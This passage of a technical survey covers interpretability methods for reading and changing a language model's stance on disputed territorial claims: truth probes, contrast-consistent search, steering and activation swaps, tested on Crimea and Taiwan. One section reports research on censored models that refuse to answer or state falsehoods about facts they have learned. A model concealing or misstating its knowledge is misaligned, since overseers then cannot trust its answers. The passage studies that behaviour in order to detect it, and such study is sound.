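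Training a probe only on settled facts avoids giving it a verdict on Crimea, but makes its score for Crimea harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark limited some of their training sets to "uncontroversial, unambiguous" statements, as Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. "Kazan is in Russia" is true, but nearly everyone also believes it, reference books state it and nobody denies it. Because settled facts have all these properties, the training can't show which of them the probe detects. A claim about Crimea may have only some of them, so a score of 0.8 for Ukraine's claim could mean that the model treats it as true, or that the claim resembles statements most sources accept. Schouten and colleagues relay a similar warning from Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a probe may detect how commonly people hold a belief.

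Even when a statement's truth is settled, its label may not match what the model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but if the model's training data never mentioned Bissau, the model has no verdict for the probe to find. A tester can reduce this problem by training the probe only on places that the model assigns to the right country in several wordings.

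### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to train a probe without labels. The method, contrast-consistent search, starts from the idea that a statement and its denial can't both be true.

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Call the two texts *x*⁺ and *x*⁻.
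2. Save the model's activation for each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last.
4. Train a probe that turns each activation into a probability *p*, choosing its weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = [p(*x*⁺) − (1 − p(*x*⁻))]² + min(p(*x*⁺), p(*x*⁻))²

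The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term is small only when one of the two is close to 0.

Suppose that for one question p(*x*⁺) is 0.9 and p(*x*⁻) is 0.2. The loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If the two values are swapped, the loss is (0.2 − 0.1)² + 0.2² = 0.05. Because the loss is symmetric, a probe that reverses every verdict does just as well. Training therefore separates the answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and for their evaluation they tried both ways of labeling the groups and kept the more accurate one. This requires an answer key, although they also outline a way to label the groups without one.

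A tester studying Crimea could label the groups using a fact that both governments accept. If "Does Kazan belong to Russia? Yes" falls into the first group, the model treats that group as true. The tester then checks which group contains "Does Crimea belong to Ukraine? Yes".

Across ten datasets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for bias towards one answer. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy didn't fall.

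All of these questions had clear answers, and the loss favours clear answers. If a probe gave 0.7 to Ukraine's claim and 0.6 to its denial, because the model had learned from a lot of text on both sides, the loss would be 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25. Training therefore discourages the readings a tester would most want to see for a disputed claim. Burns and colleagues list questions without clear-cut answers as future work.

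### A probe can find somebody else's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could track whether the Russian government would answer yes, giving p(*x*⁺) = 1 and p(*x*⁻) = 0 when it would and the reverse when it would not. Both terms of the loss would then be 0 for every question. A probe that tracked whether the question mentions a river could also reach zero loss.

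The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to see whether training finds them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews, then trained probes meant to detect whether a review was positive. Many of the probes detected the added word instead and classified the reviews no better than chance. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to detect whether the review was positive. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

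In another experiment, the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion on the text in question and showed only that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. For texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the answer Alice would have given. Other label-free methods mostly gave the correct answer.

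Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes might not represent Alice's opinion. In the film reviews, they could be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's line matches the one at the end. Either way, the probes weren't detecting the model's own verdict. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the original method's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

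This matters more for disputed facts than for film reviews. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of different political groups and cultures, because doing so helps predict what people write. A model trained on news from Russia and Ukraine probably represents what Kyiv and Moscow each say about Crimea, and either position could be more prominent than any verdict of the model's own. To check for this, the tester can adapt the Alice experiment by adding "Alice thinks this is false" at random to statements about Kazan and Poltava. If the probe's readings change to match Alice's opinion, the probe isn't fit to use on Crimea.

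### Separating a judgment from the way a model expresses it

Bllossom, the Korean model in Kim and Kim's survey, gave contradictory answers about Goguryeo in different formats. It may have judged the dispute differently in each format, or it may just tend to answer "true". *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) offers a way to tell these explanations apart.

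In one experiment, researchers asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and trained a simple probe on the activation just before the model replied. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, was 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing. When they changed the question to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650, although the proposed answers were the same.

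To repair it, the researchers gave the model the same input under two different instructions and subtracted one activation from the other. Since the input hadn't changed, the difference should reflect the instruction. Over many inputs, the differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically about eight, which they call the expression subspace. If the columns of a matrix *E* are these directions and *w* is the probe's direction, the repaired probe is

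*w*′ = (*I* − *EE*ᵀ)*w*

which is *w* without the part that lies in the subspace. They left the negated question out when they estimated the subspace for this test.

| Judgment, with the question negated | Original probe | Repaired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| Is the response safe? | 0.480 | 0.891 |

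The subspace is found without labels, but in these tests the probe's direction *w* still came from benchmark answers. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues replaced those answers with the model's own "Yes" and "No" replies to the ordinary question. The repaired probe predicted these replies from activations recorded under the negated question, with a median AUROC of 0.924. Where the model's replies to the two questions contradicted each other, the probe still predicted the ordinary reply with an AUROC of 0.953.

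This second version suits disputed facts better, because the tester can train it on the model's own replies about undisputed places, without an answer key. It would measure whether the model is inclined to accept a claim, which is all the tester needs. But nobody has shown that it works on disputed claims. The experiments covered yes-or-no judgments on benchmarks with labeled answers, in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

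Applying the method to languages without changing it would also be risky. The surveys suggest that a model's claim about Crimea can change with the language. If a tester compared activations for the same Crimea question in Russian and Ukrainian and removed the difference as mere expression, they could remove the effect they want to measure. Jang and colleagues tested a similar concern by estimating the subspace only from inputs on which the model expressed the same judgment both times, and most of the improvement remained. For languages, the tester could estimate the subspace from questions about places like Kazan, where the answer should be the same in both languages.

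Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid labels by using the model's own probabilities. At each point in a response, they calculate

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where each probability covers a fixed list of ways to give that answer. In arithmetic tasks, δ settled on the model's eventual answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the model stated it. In one task the model was right only 84.4% of the time, but the last value of δ before the answer always matched the reply. So δ measures what the model is about to say, not what is true. For Crimea, a tester could compare "Ukraine" and "Russia" in the same way, but the result would be an early reading of the stated answer.

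### True, false and neither

All of these probes place a statement somewhere between true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that they need a third category. Writing φ for a statement and *K* for what the model has learned, they define φ as

- true for the model if P(φ | *K*) reaches a threshold
- false if P(not φ | *K*) reaches a threshold
- neither if both fall short.

The dataset contains about 22,700 statements on where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because no model can have learned anything about those names.

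Most earlier probes use only the activations at the last word or punctuation mark of a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead give their classifier the activations for every word, and it learns from whole statements which positions carry a signal. They then keep the highest-scoring positions in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and train a second classifier on those. They do this once for each label (true, false and neither), separating it from the other two, and combine the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

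They tested the method on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes with only two categories often confidently classified statements about the invented cities as true or false, even with an added procedure for indicating uncertainty. The new probe did better, especially on subjects outside its training data. Its directions for "true" and "false" were nearly independent rather than opposite, scoring 1.93 on a measure that is 1 when they lie on a single line and 2 when they are fully independent.

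To test whether the model used the "true" direction, the researchers added it to the activation just before a statement's final words and compared its effect on the correct ending with its effect on a random one. The difference was 0.439 standardized units, compared with 0.155 for the simple probe that subtracts averages. An older probe reached 0.411 even though it worked poorly on new topics, so a direction can influence the output without reliably indicating whether a statement is true.

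### Too little support or too much

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad include "contested claims" among the statements for which a model has too little support on either side. That could describe an obscure dispute such as the one over Loaita Cay, but Crimea is different, because a model has probably read a lot of text supporting each country's claim. Two pairs of invented numbers illustrate the difference, with both thresholds set at 0.75.

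| Statement | Support for it | Support for its denial | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staakess is in Marbate | 0.10 | 0.10 | neither |
| Crimea belongs to Ukraine | 0.85 | 0.80 | true and false at once |

The second pair adds up to 1.65, so its two scores can't be the probabilities of a statement and its denial. They are better understood as separate measures of support. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the assumption that the two must add up to 1, so their definitions allow this case, but they don't give it a category. If a tester rescales each pair to add up to 1, Staakess becomes 0.50 and 0.50, and Crimea becomes about 0.52 and 0.48. Both then count as "neither", so the tester can't distinguish a model that has learned nothing from one that has learned both sides.

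The probe's final step could hide the difference in the same way, since its three probabilities also have to add up to 1. The tester should record the separate "true" and "false" scores before this step combines them. It is uncertain how these scores would behave on a disputed claim, because no statement in the training data was an example of both.

The invented island of Orvenna would test whether the probe can distinguish a model that has learned neither claim from one that has learned both. If the probe gives the same scores for "Orvenna belongs to Canada" in the original model and in the copy trained on both claims, it can't distinguish the two cases, and a "neither" result for Crimea wouldn't show which one applies.

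### When the context takes a side

A probe's score for a statement also depends on the text before it. Schouten and colleagues gave four models of 7 or 13 billion parameters a premise followed by a conclusion, and measured how the premise changed the probe's score for the conclusion. In Llama 2 7B, one probe's average score for conclusions from school science questions was 0.50 without a premise. The average rose to 0.78 after a supporting premise and fell to 0.24 after a contradicting one, as a reasonable reader's confidence would.

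But text that should have made no difference also changed the scores. Random characters in place of a premise changed this probe's score about as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise had nearly the same effect. Probes trained on examples that included premises did better, but irrelevant text still had at least about half the effect of the real premise. In the one model that Schouten and colleagues tested both with and without instruction tuning, the tuned version depended more on whether the prompt presented a premise as correct. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation.

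If so, a prompt that begins "After the illegal annexation of Crimea" or "Since Crimea rejoined Russia" could change the reading before the model reaches the claim. A speaker could have a similar effect, as Alice did. The language of the prompt might too, although neither study tested it. If the reading changes, a tester would need to determine whether the model treats the claim differently in the new context or represents the same attitude along a different direction, which the probe then misreads. Zhang and colleagues found signs of the second explanation. Linear probes recovered δ well within each kind of prompt, with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96, but were less accurate on a kind of prompt they hadn't been trained on.

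Settled facts can also help show whether a difference between languages comes from the model or the probe. Suppose a probe trained on English statements sorts claims about Kazan and Poltava correctly in both Russian and Ukrainian, but gives Ukraine's claim to Crimea a score of 0.3 in Russian and 0.8 in Ukrainian. The model then probably treats the claim differently in the two languages. If the probe instead fails on Kazan in Ukrainian, the tester should retrain it in Ukrainian before interpreting its scores for Crimea. The tester should also put an irrelevant sentence before each claim to measure how much this changes the score.

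### What a reading adds to the reliance test

A truth probe works on statements, and the mountain question doesn't state which country Crimea belongs to. The tester therefore has to run the probe on a separate prompt that does, which is more like asking the model directly than measuring the hidden first hop.

The probe mainly helps explain the result of the reliance test. Suppose that removing "Russia" makes "Elbrus" much less likely, but the probe gives Ukraine's claim a high score and Russia's a low one. The two results may rest on different senses of "belongs to". The tester can check this by taking new readings for "Russia administers Crimea" and "Russia holds legal title to Crimea". If neither removal has much effect, low scores for both claims would suggest that the model hasn't learned enough about Crimea, while high scores for both would make a shortcut or a faulty removal more likely.

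Small disagreements between a probe and a model's answer deserve little weight. Liu, Casper and colleagues found that most disagreements occurred when at least one of the two was uncertain. If the model's answer leans slightly towards "Russia" and the probe's result leans slightly towards Ukraine, the tester hasn't discovered a concealed belief.

The tester also has to check by intervention that the model uses what the probe reads, since a readable concept may play no part in the answer. Existing interventions only partly show this. When Schouten and colleagues moved premises towards "false" along a probe's direction, the score for conclusions that followed from them fell by up to about ten percentage points, but they measured this with the same probe, not with the model's answers. Jang and colleagues raised the share of the model's verdicts that were "correct" by 9.3 percentage points by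 moving activations along their original probe's direction, from one standard deviation below their normal position to one above. However, the model gave those verdicts directly, without having to look up a second fact.

A tester could extend these experiments by writing both claims into a prompt, each attributed to its government, followed by the mountain question. Moving the activations for Russia's claim towards "true" should make "Elbrus" more likely, and moving those for Ukraine's should make "Hoverla" more likely. Moving the activations the same distance in an unrelated direction should have neither effect. If moving them towards "true" doesn't change the probabilities of the answers, the probe may be reading something that the model uses only when it judges a statement. If the probabilities do change as expected, the model uses the probe's direction to weigh claims in the prompt, but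 the tester still needs the reliance score to find out which country the model recalls when the prompt contains neither claim.

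## Changing a model's stance on a disputed claim from inside

Researchers have changed models' answers about Taiwan, the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and left-right politics by altering the models' activations or weights. These experiments are closer to the Crimea test than surveys and probes are, because they change the model's computation and measure the effect on its answers. But an answer can change either because the intervention altered the claim the model was using or because it pushed the model towards one side's answers regardless of what it was using.

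### One statement in two scripts

Ko used only Taiwan's Traditional characters in his February benchmark. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, from October 2026, he compared them with the mainland's Simplified characters by converting each statement character by character, without changing its words.

He tested NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each alongside a version that other people had edited to refuse less. The models judged 22 pairs of statements in both scripts and in English. Sixteen pairs were about Taiwan's status. One statement in each supported the position of the Republic of China (ROC), whose government administers Taiwan, and the other supported that of the People's Republic of China (PRC).

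The original Bolt affirmed "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. In Traditional characters, it also gave a probability of only 0.12 to "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China", so the 0.06 doesn't indicate agreement with the ROC's position.

Ko therefore scored the statements in pairs. He asked about each one in three wordings, averaged the probability of "yes", and calculated

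d = P(yes to the ROC statement) − P(yes to the PRC statement)

The index S is the average of *d* over the pairs. A model scores +1 if it always sides with the ROC and −1 if it always sides with the PRC. The control pairs have the same form but concern Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, as in "South Korea belongs to North Korea".

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English | Control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
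| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 | +0.94 to +0.99 |
| Bolt, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 | +0.94 to +0.99 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 | +0.92 to +0.94 |
| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.97 to +0.98 |

The models judge the control statements equally well in both scripts, so the gap is specific to Taiwan. Bolt's +0.05 in Simplified characters is an average of strong verdicts in both directions, so it doesn't indicate indifference. For example, the original Bolt scored −0.84 in Simplified characters and +0.75 in Traditional ones on whether the PRC has jurisdiction over Taiwan.

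Pairing the statements also prevented a mistake about the edited models. In a small pilot, the edited Bolt had switched to "yes" when Ko asked in Traditional characters whether Taiwan was part of the PRC. He suspected that the edit had exposed a hidden pro-PRC position. The full study found instead that the edit had made the model generally more likely to say "yes". The probability of "yes" rose from 0.42 to 0.60 for the PRC question and from 0.22 to 0.51 for "Is Taiwan a country?"

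Qwen's answers moved towards the ROC's side when an edit made it refuse less, but the edited model still affirmed that Taiwan was part of the PRC, with probabilities of 0.77 to 0.98. A model can therefore refuse less and still state the same claim. The edit doesn't show whether the model uses that claim for anything besides stating it.

The scripts may matter because of who writes in them. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found terms typical of PRC writing in 14.5% of the Simplified documents that mentioned Taiwan and 3.9% of the Traditional ones. Neither model was necessarily trained on these documents, but a model trained on similar ones could learn to treat the script as a sign of which side wrote the text it is continuing.

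### Two attempts at steering

Ko tried to close the gap in the edited Bolt by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations. For half of the Taiwan pairs, he averaged the difference in activations between the Traditional and Simplified versions of each prompt. He then subtracted the part of this difference that also appeared in the control pairs, so that the direction would capture the effect of the script that was specific to Taiwan.

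On the other half of the pairs, this direction separated the two scripts clearly in every layer he recorded between 20 and 80. Adding it at normal strengths never changed the 0.39 gap between the scripts by more than 0.02. Adding it at a hundred times the average difference made the model's answers worse on everything, including the questions about Japan.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes similar failures. Across 24 families of paired concepts, steering had no effect when a concept was present in the activations but not in a form the model's output stage could read. Something like this may have happened in Bolt, although Ko did not check. He suggests that the model's preference comes from many separate passages of training text and would therefore be harder to shift with one direction than a single trained habit such as refusing.

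In his other attempt, he tried to change the stance itself. He appended "yes" or "no" to each training prompt so that the answer took either the ROC's side or the PRC's, then averaged the difference between the two sets of activations to get a direction. Each set contained equal numbers of "yes" and "no", so the direction could not simply make the model more agreeable. He chose the layer and strength by a rule he had written beforehand, and tested the result on eight new pairs about topics such as who issues Taiwan's passports and currency.

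Index S rose by 0.05 in Traditional characters, 0.06 in Simplified characters and 0.04 in English, though the margin of error for English included zero. Subtracting the direction lowered the scores by 0.07 to 0.11, partly because they started high and had more room to fall than to rise. The gap between the scripts hardly changed. When Ko asked in Simplified characters whether the ROC (Taiwan) was part of the PRC, the steered model still began its answer with "Yes".

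This direction pushes verdicts on many statements at once. A larger gain would have shown that Ko could push the verdicts further, but not which claim had originally produced them. He got a much larger effect from a four-sentence instruction stating that the ROC (Taiwan) was a sovereign state, which raised the edited Qwen's scores to between +0.93 and +0.97. The model was following its prompt, as it would if a tester began the mountain question with "Given that Crimea belongs to Ukraine".

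### The name of the state changes the verdict

Most of Ko's statements call the state "Taiwan", and some call the PRC "China". He repeated the statements using "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and the PRC's full name instead. Every model's score rose in every script, by 0.10 to 0.33. In Simplified characters, the original Bolt's probability for the answer that Taiwan is part of the PRC fell from 0.91 to 0.23.

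Under the old wording, the margin of error for Bolt's score in Simplified characters ran from −0.22 to +0.31, so a tester would have concluded that the model favoured neither side. Under the new wording, it ran from +0.11 to +0.40, so the tester would have concluded that the model favoured the ROC. The gap between the scripts remained, at 0.49 compared with 0.53 under the old wording.

Ko offers two explanations. PRC sources often state that Taiwan is part of China but rarely that the Republic of China is part of the PRC, since in their view the ROC ended in 1949. A model that has learned the statement about Taiwan may not apply it to the less common name. Alternatively, the longer name may suggest a Taiwanese source, as Traditional characters do. But adding "(Taiwan)" doesn't always favor the ROC's position. When Ko asked in Traditional characters whether the ROC was a sovereign state, the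 addition lowered Bolt's probability of "yes" from 0.87 to 0.65.

The word "China" is also ambiguous. When the statements were written in Traditional characters, Bolt gave a probability of 0.48 to the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China's territory, but only 0.03 when the statement named the PRC and the ROC (Taiwan). Under the ROC's constitution, "China" can mean the Republic of China, so a person could accept the first version without accepting Beijing's claim.

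### A constitution as the answer key

Ko, the Taiwanese legislator, proposes the ROC Constitution as the reference for factual questions about Taiwan. He acknowledges that no reference is neutral, but argues that Taiwan's rival parties share this one, since every directly elected president since 1996 has taken office under it.

A tester aligned with the PRC would object that Beijing is also a party to the dispute and doesn't accept that constitution, so using it as the reference would settle the question in favour of one claimant before testing began. A neutral tester might add that the index mixes questions of administration with questions of legal title, so a model could earn a positive score mainly from correct answers about who runs the island and the date of its national day.

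These objections apply to calling a high score accurate. They matter less for the gap between the scripts, because a PRC-aligned tester who reversed every label would find a gap of the same size with the opposite sign. Such a tester might still want to add different statements, and should be able to.

Ko also criticises earlier Taiwan benchmarks, including his own, for scoring answers by searching for forbidden phrases. When he applied these scoring rules to the answers in his October study, 16 failed only because they contained a sentence such as "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China", which denies the claim but includes the forbidden phrase. A tester who scores long answers has to distinguish stating a claim from reporting or rejecting it.

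### Features that one model has and another lacks

Ko chose his directions in advance. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken instead searched for differences between two models without specifying a topic. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a common list of features, or directions, for reconstructing both models' activations on the same text. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn features that both models share, so the researchers reserved part of the list for each model. A feature reserved for Qwen can't help reconstruct Llama's activations, so it can capture something that only Qwen represents that way.

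They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Among Qwen's reserved features, they found one linked to official Chinese positions. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Amplifying the feature made Qwen write something resembling government propaganda, while suppressing it made Qwen answer the question. Across 30 prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 rated Qwen's answers as closer to the Chinese Communist Party's positions after amplification and further from them after suppression. Steering Llama with the feature had almost no effect.

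Amplifying the feature also made Qwen bring up the Party in answers about other countries, which suggests that it pushes the model towards a subject and a tone rather than changing one fact. The separate feature for Taiwan's sovereignty is a better candidate for targeting a specific claim. But when the researchers repeated the training from two other random starting points, they found the narrower Chinese features less consistently than the broad one, which appeared every time.

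Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that Llama may have the same concept in another form. A feature that appears only in Qwen is therefore not evidence that only Qwen has learned Beijing's claim.

Suppressing a feature is closer to the reliance test than amplifying one, but the researchers measured the overall slant of the answers. A tester could set the Taiwan feature to zero while the model answers a two-hop question, then check whether the answer implied by the PRC's claim becomes less likely. Subtracting a fixed amount instead could push the model towards the opposite position even if the feature had not been active.

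Other studies have steered models' broader political views. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a direction between liberal and conservative text to selected attention heads. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) patches neurons associated with political stance and has GPT-4o-mini label the answers left-leaning or right-leaning. An ideology such as conservatism differs from a candidate claim because it doesn't imply a particular answer, such as the name of a mountain or anthem.

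### Facts a model holds but does not state

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a model's answers can omit facts it has learned. The researchers asked Chinese models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong. The models often refused or made false statements, but sometimes answered correctly. The researchers then trained one of the models on general examples of honesty, and the share of reference facts it stated over ten answers per question rose from 26% to 73%. The examples didn't mention these subjects, so the model must have learned the facts earlier.

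A model can therefore encode a claim that surveying its answers would not reveal. The study doesn't test whether the model uses such a claim without stating it. Testing this would require a question whose intermediate step is a fact the model normally doesn't state, but whose final answer it readily gives.

The scoring also reintroduces an answer key. Casademunt and colleagues took their reference facts from GPT-4.1-mini's answers, keeping those that appeared at least three times in 20 answers. Gemini 3 Flash checked the facts, then judged whether each response stated or contradicted them. This may be reasonable for well-documented events, but for a question of sovereignty it would make a view shared by two American models the standard of truth. A tester could keep the method but replace the single list of facts with a list of each party's claims, and have the judge model record which claims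 each answer asserts. People from both sides could then check a sample of its decisions.

### Why steering is weaker evidence than a swap

Steering and a bridge swap can look alike because both change activations and can change the answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with a precise edit in a puzzle where they knew what the model should compute next.

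Researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of this bit but left the written text alone. In two versions of the puzzle, the model then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they also changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the model was calculating from the new value and not just repeating an answer that the edit had supplied.

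They then tried a common kind of steering vector, made by averaging activations from successful examples. It produced the intended next state 64% of the time in the version of the puzzle where the precise edit had worked 80% of the time. But the vector mostly changed other parts of the activation, with only about 6–13% of its squared length in the part that held the bit. Someone who looked only at the answers might have missed this difference between the methods.

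Tests on ordinary language tasks gave a similar result. In a Qwen model changing verbs to the past tense, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations with and without the task. In a Llama model translating English into Spanish, they were 26 times as long. The vectors had little effect when shortened to the typical length. Steering can therefore succeed without recreating what the model normally does, but these tests don't show how common this is, because Shih and colleagues chose two settings where steering worked well.

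Steering can show that a direction can change a model's stance on a disputed fact. To show that the model relies on its own claim, a tester must also show that removing the claim hurts the model's performance, and that replacing it with a rival claim changes the second-hop answer to match. Ko's "yes" and "no" questions can't test this because they have no second hop.

Patching an entire activation also doesn't guarantee that the test identifies which disputed fact the model relies on. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found the strongest effects on political stance when it patched a layer's full output at the answer position. It notes that this overwrites a fuller summary of what the model has computed so far, which could include a finished verdict.

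### Exchanging the bridge between scripts

The same model seems to favour different claims in a real dispute when almost nothing but the script changes, which makes the two scripts a good opportunity for a causal test. No published study appears to have asked the same two-hop question in both scripts and swapped the model's internal representation of the bridge entity between them.

The highest mountain would be a poor second hop because the ROC's constitutional claim has historically covered the mainland as well as Taiwan, so the answer could be Mount Everest under either government's claim. The composer of the national anthem is a safer choice because Nie Er composed the PRC's anthem and Cheng Maoyun composed the ROC's. Beijing can also accept that Cheng wrote the ROC's song without recognising the ROC. Cheng is fairly obscure, so the tester must first check that the model knows him.

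For the subject, the tester could use Kaohsiung, a city in southern Taiwan whose name, 高雄, is the same in both scripts. "The composer of the national anthem of the country that Kaohsiung belongs to is" would then be

- 高雄所屬國家的國歌作曲者是 in Traditional characters
- 高雄所属国家的国歌作曲者是 in Simplified characters.

The tester runs both prompts and measures the amounts of "PRC" and "ROC" in each activation. With *V* and *c* defined as in the spider swap, and S and T standing for the Simplified and Traditional runs, the exchange is

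*h*′(S) = *h*(S) + *V*(*c*(T) − *c*(S))

*h*′(T) = *h*(T) + *V*(*c*(S) − *c*(T))

The tester swaps the amounts of "PRC" and "ROC" between the two runs and leaves the rest of each activation unchanged. Both names are long and share several characters, so the tester would need a vector for each whole name, averaged over both scripts to avoid inserting the script as well. The model may also split the two prompts into different tokens, so the tester should match positions by word.

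The numbers below are invented.

| Run | Nie Er | Cheng Maoyun | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified, unchanged | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Simplified, with the bridge from Traditional | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Traditional, unchanged | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Traditional, with the bridge from Simplified | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The probability of "Nie Er" differs by 0.60 between the scripts. The exchange removes 0.45 of this gap (75%) in the Simplified run and recreates 0.42 of it (70%) in the Traditional run. The model's representation of the country would then account for most of the gap. If both unchanged runs named the same composer, the script would affect how the model judges statements about Taiwan but not which country it uses for this question. If the composers differed but the exchange had no effect, the model might have a shortcut that depends on the script, or the vectors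 might not have captured its representation of the country.

To tell these apart, the tester needs questions whose bridge is undisputed. A question about Chengdu would work for the PRC. The ROC is harder because Beijing claims every place the ROC governs today. But both governments accept that Nanjing belonged to the ROC in 1947, so the tester can ask who composed the anthem of the country Nanjing belonged to that year. Moving the bridge from the Nanjing question into the Chengdu question should change the Chengdu answer from Nie Er to Cheng Maoyun.

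*Bridge Routing Heads* tested two large models on the same undisputed two-hop questions in five languages, including Chinese. Some attention heads carried the bridge in every language, while others were almost entirely specific to one. Strengthening the general heads corrected up to 51.7% of the questions that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. So a model can have the bridge but fail to pass it on in a particular language. The two Chinese scripts probably share more heads than two languages do, but the study didn't compare them.

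*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measures changes in the output language separately from transfers of content when it patches between languages. The tester should likewise count Nie Er's name in either script as the same answer, or a switch from 聂耳 to 聶耳 would look like a change of claim. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) patches between language varieties and adds two useful controls: patching a run with its own activations, which should change nothing, and patching it with activations from a mismatched question. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses 50 random directions drawn from the part of the activations that varies most, which is a stricter comparison than using directions the model may hardly use.

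The exchanged activations could also carry the answer itself. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) patched activations from "add 10, then double" into "add 100, then double" and found that this mainly made the first problem's final answer more likely, rather than passing on its intermediate sum for the second problem to use. The tester should therefore add a control like the currency donor for Osaka, taking the bridge from a question about the country's internet domain instead of its anthem.

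Like any swap, the exchange can create a route to the answer that the model wasn't using. The tester therefore has to remove "PRC" from the Simplified run and "ROC" from the Traditional run without inserting anything. If "Nie Er" then becomes much less likely in the Simplified run and "Cheng Maoyun" in the Traditional run, the model relied on a different claim in each script.
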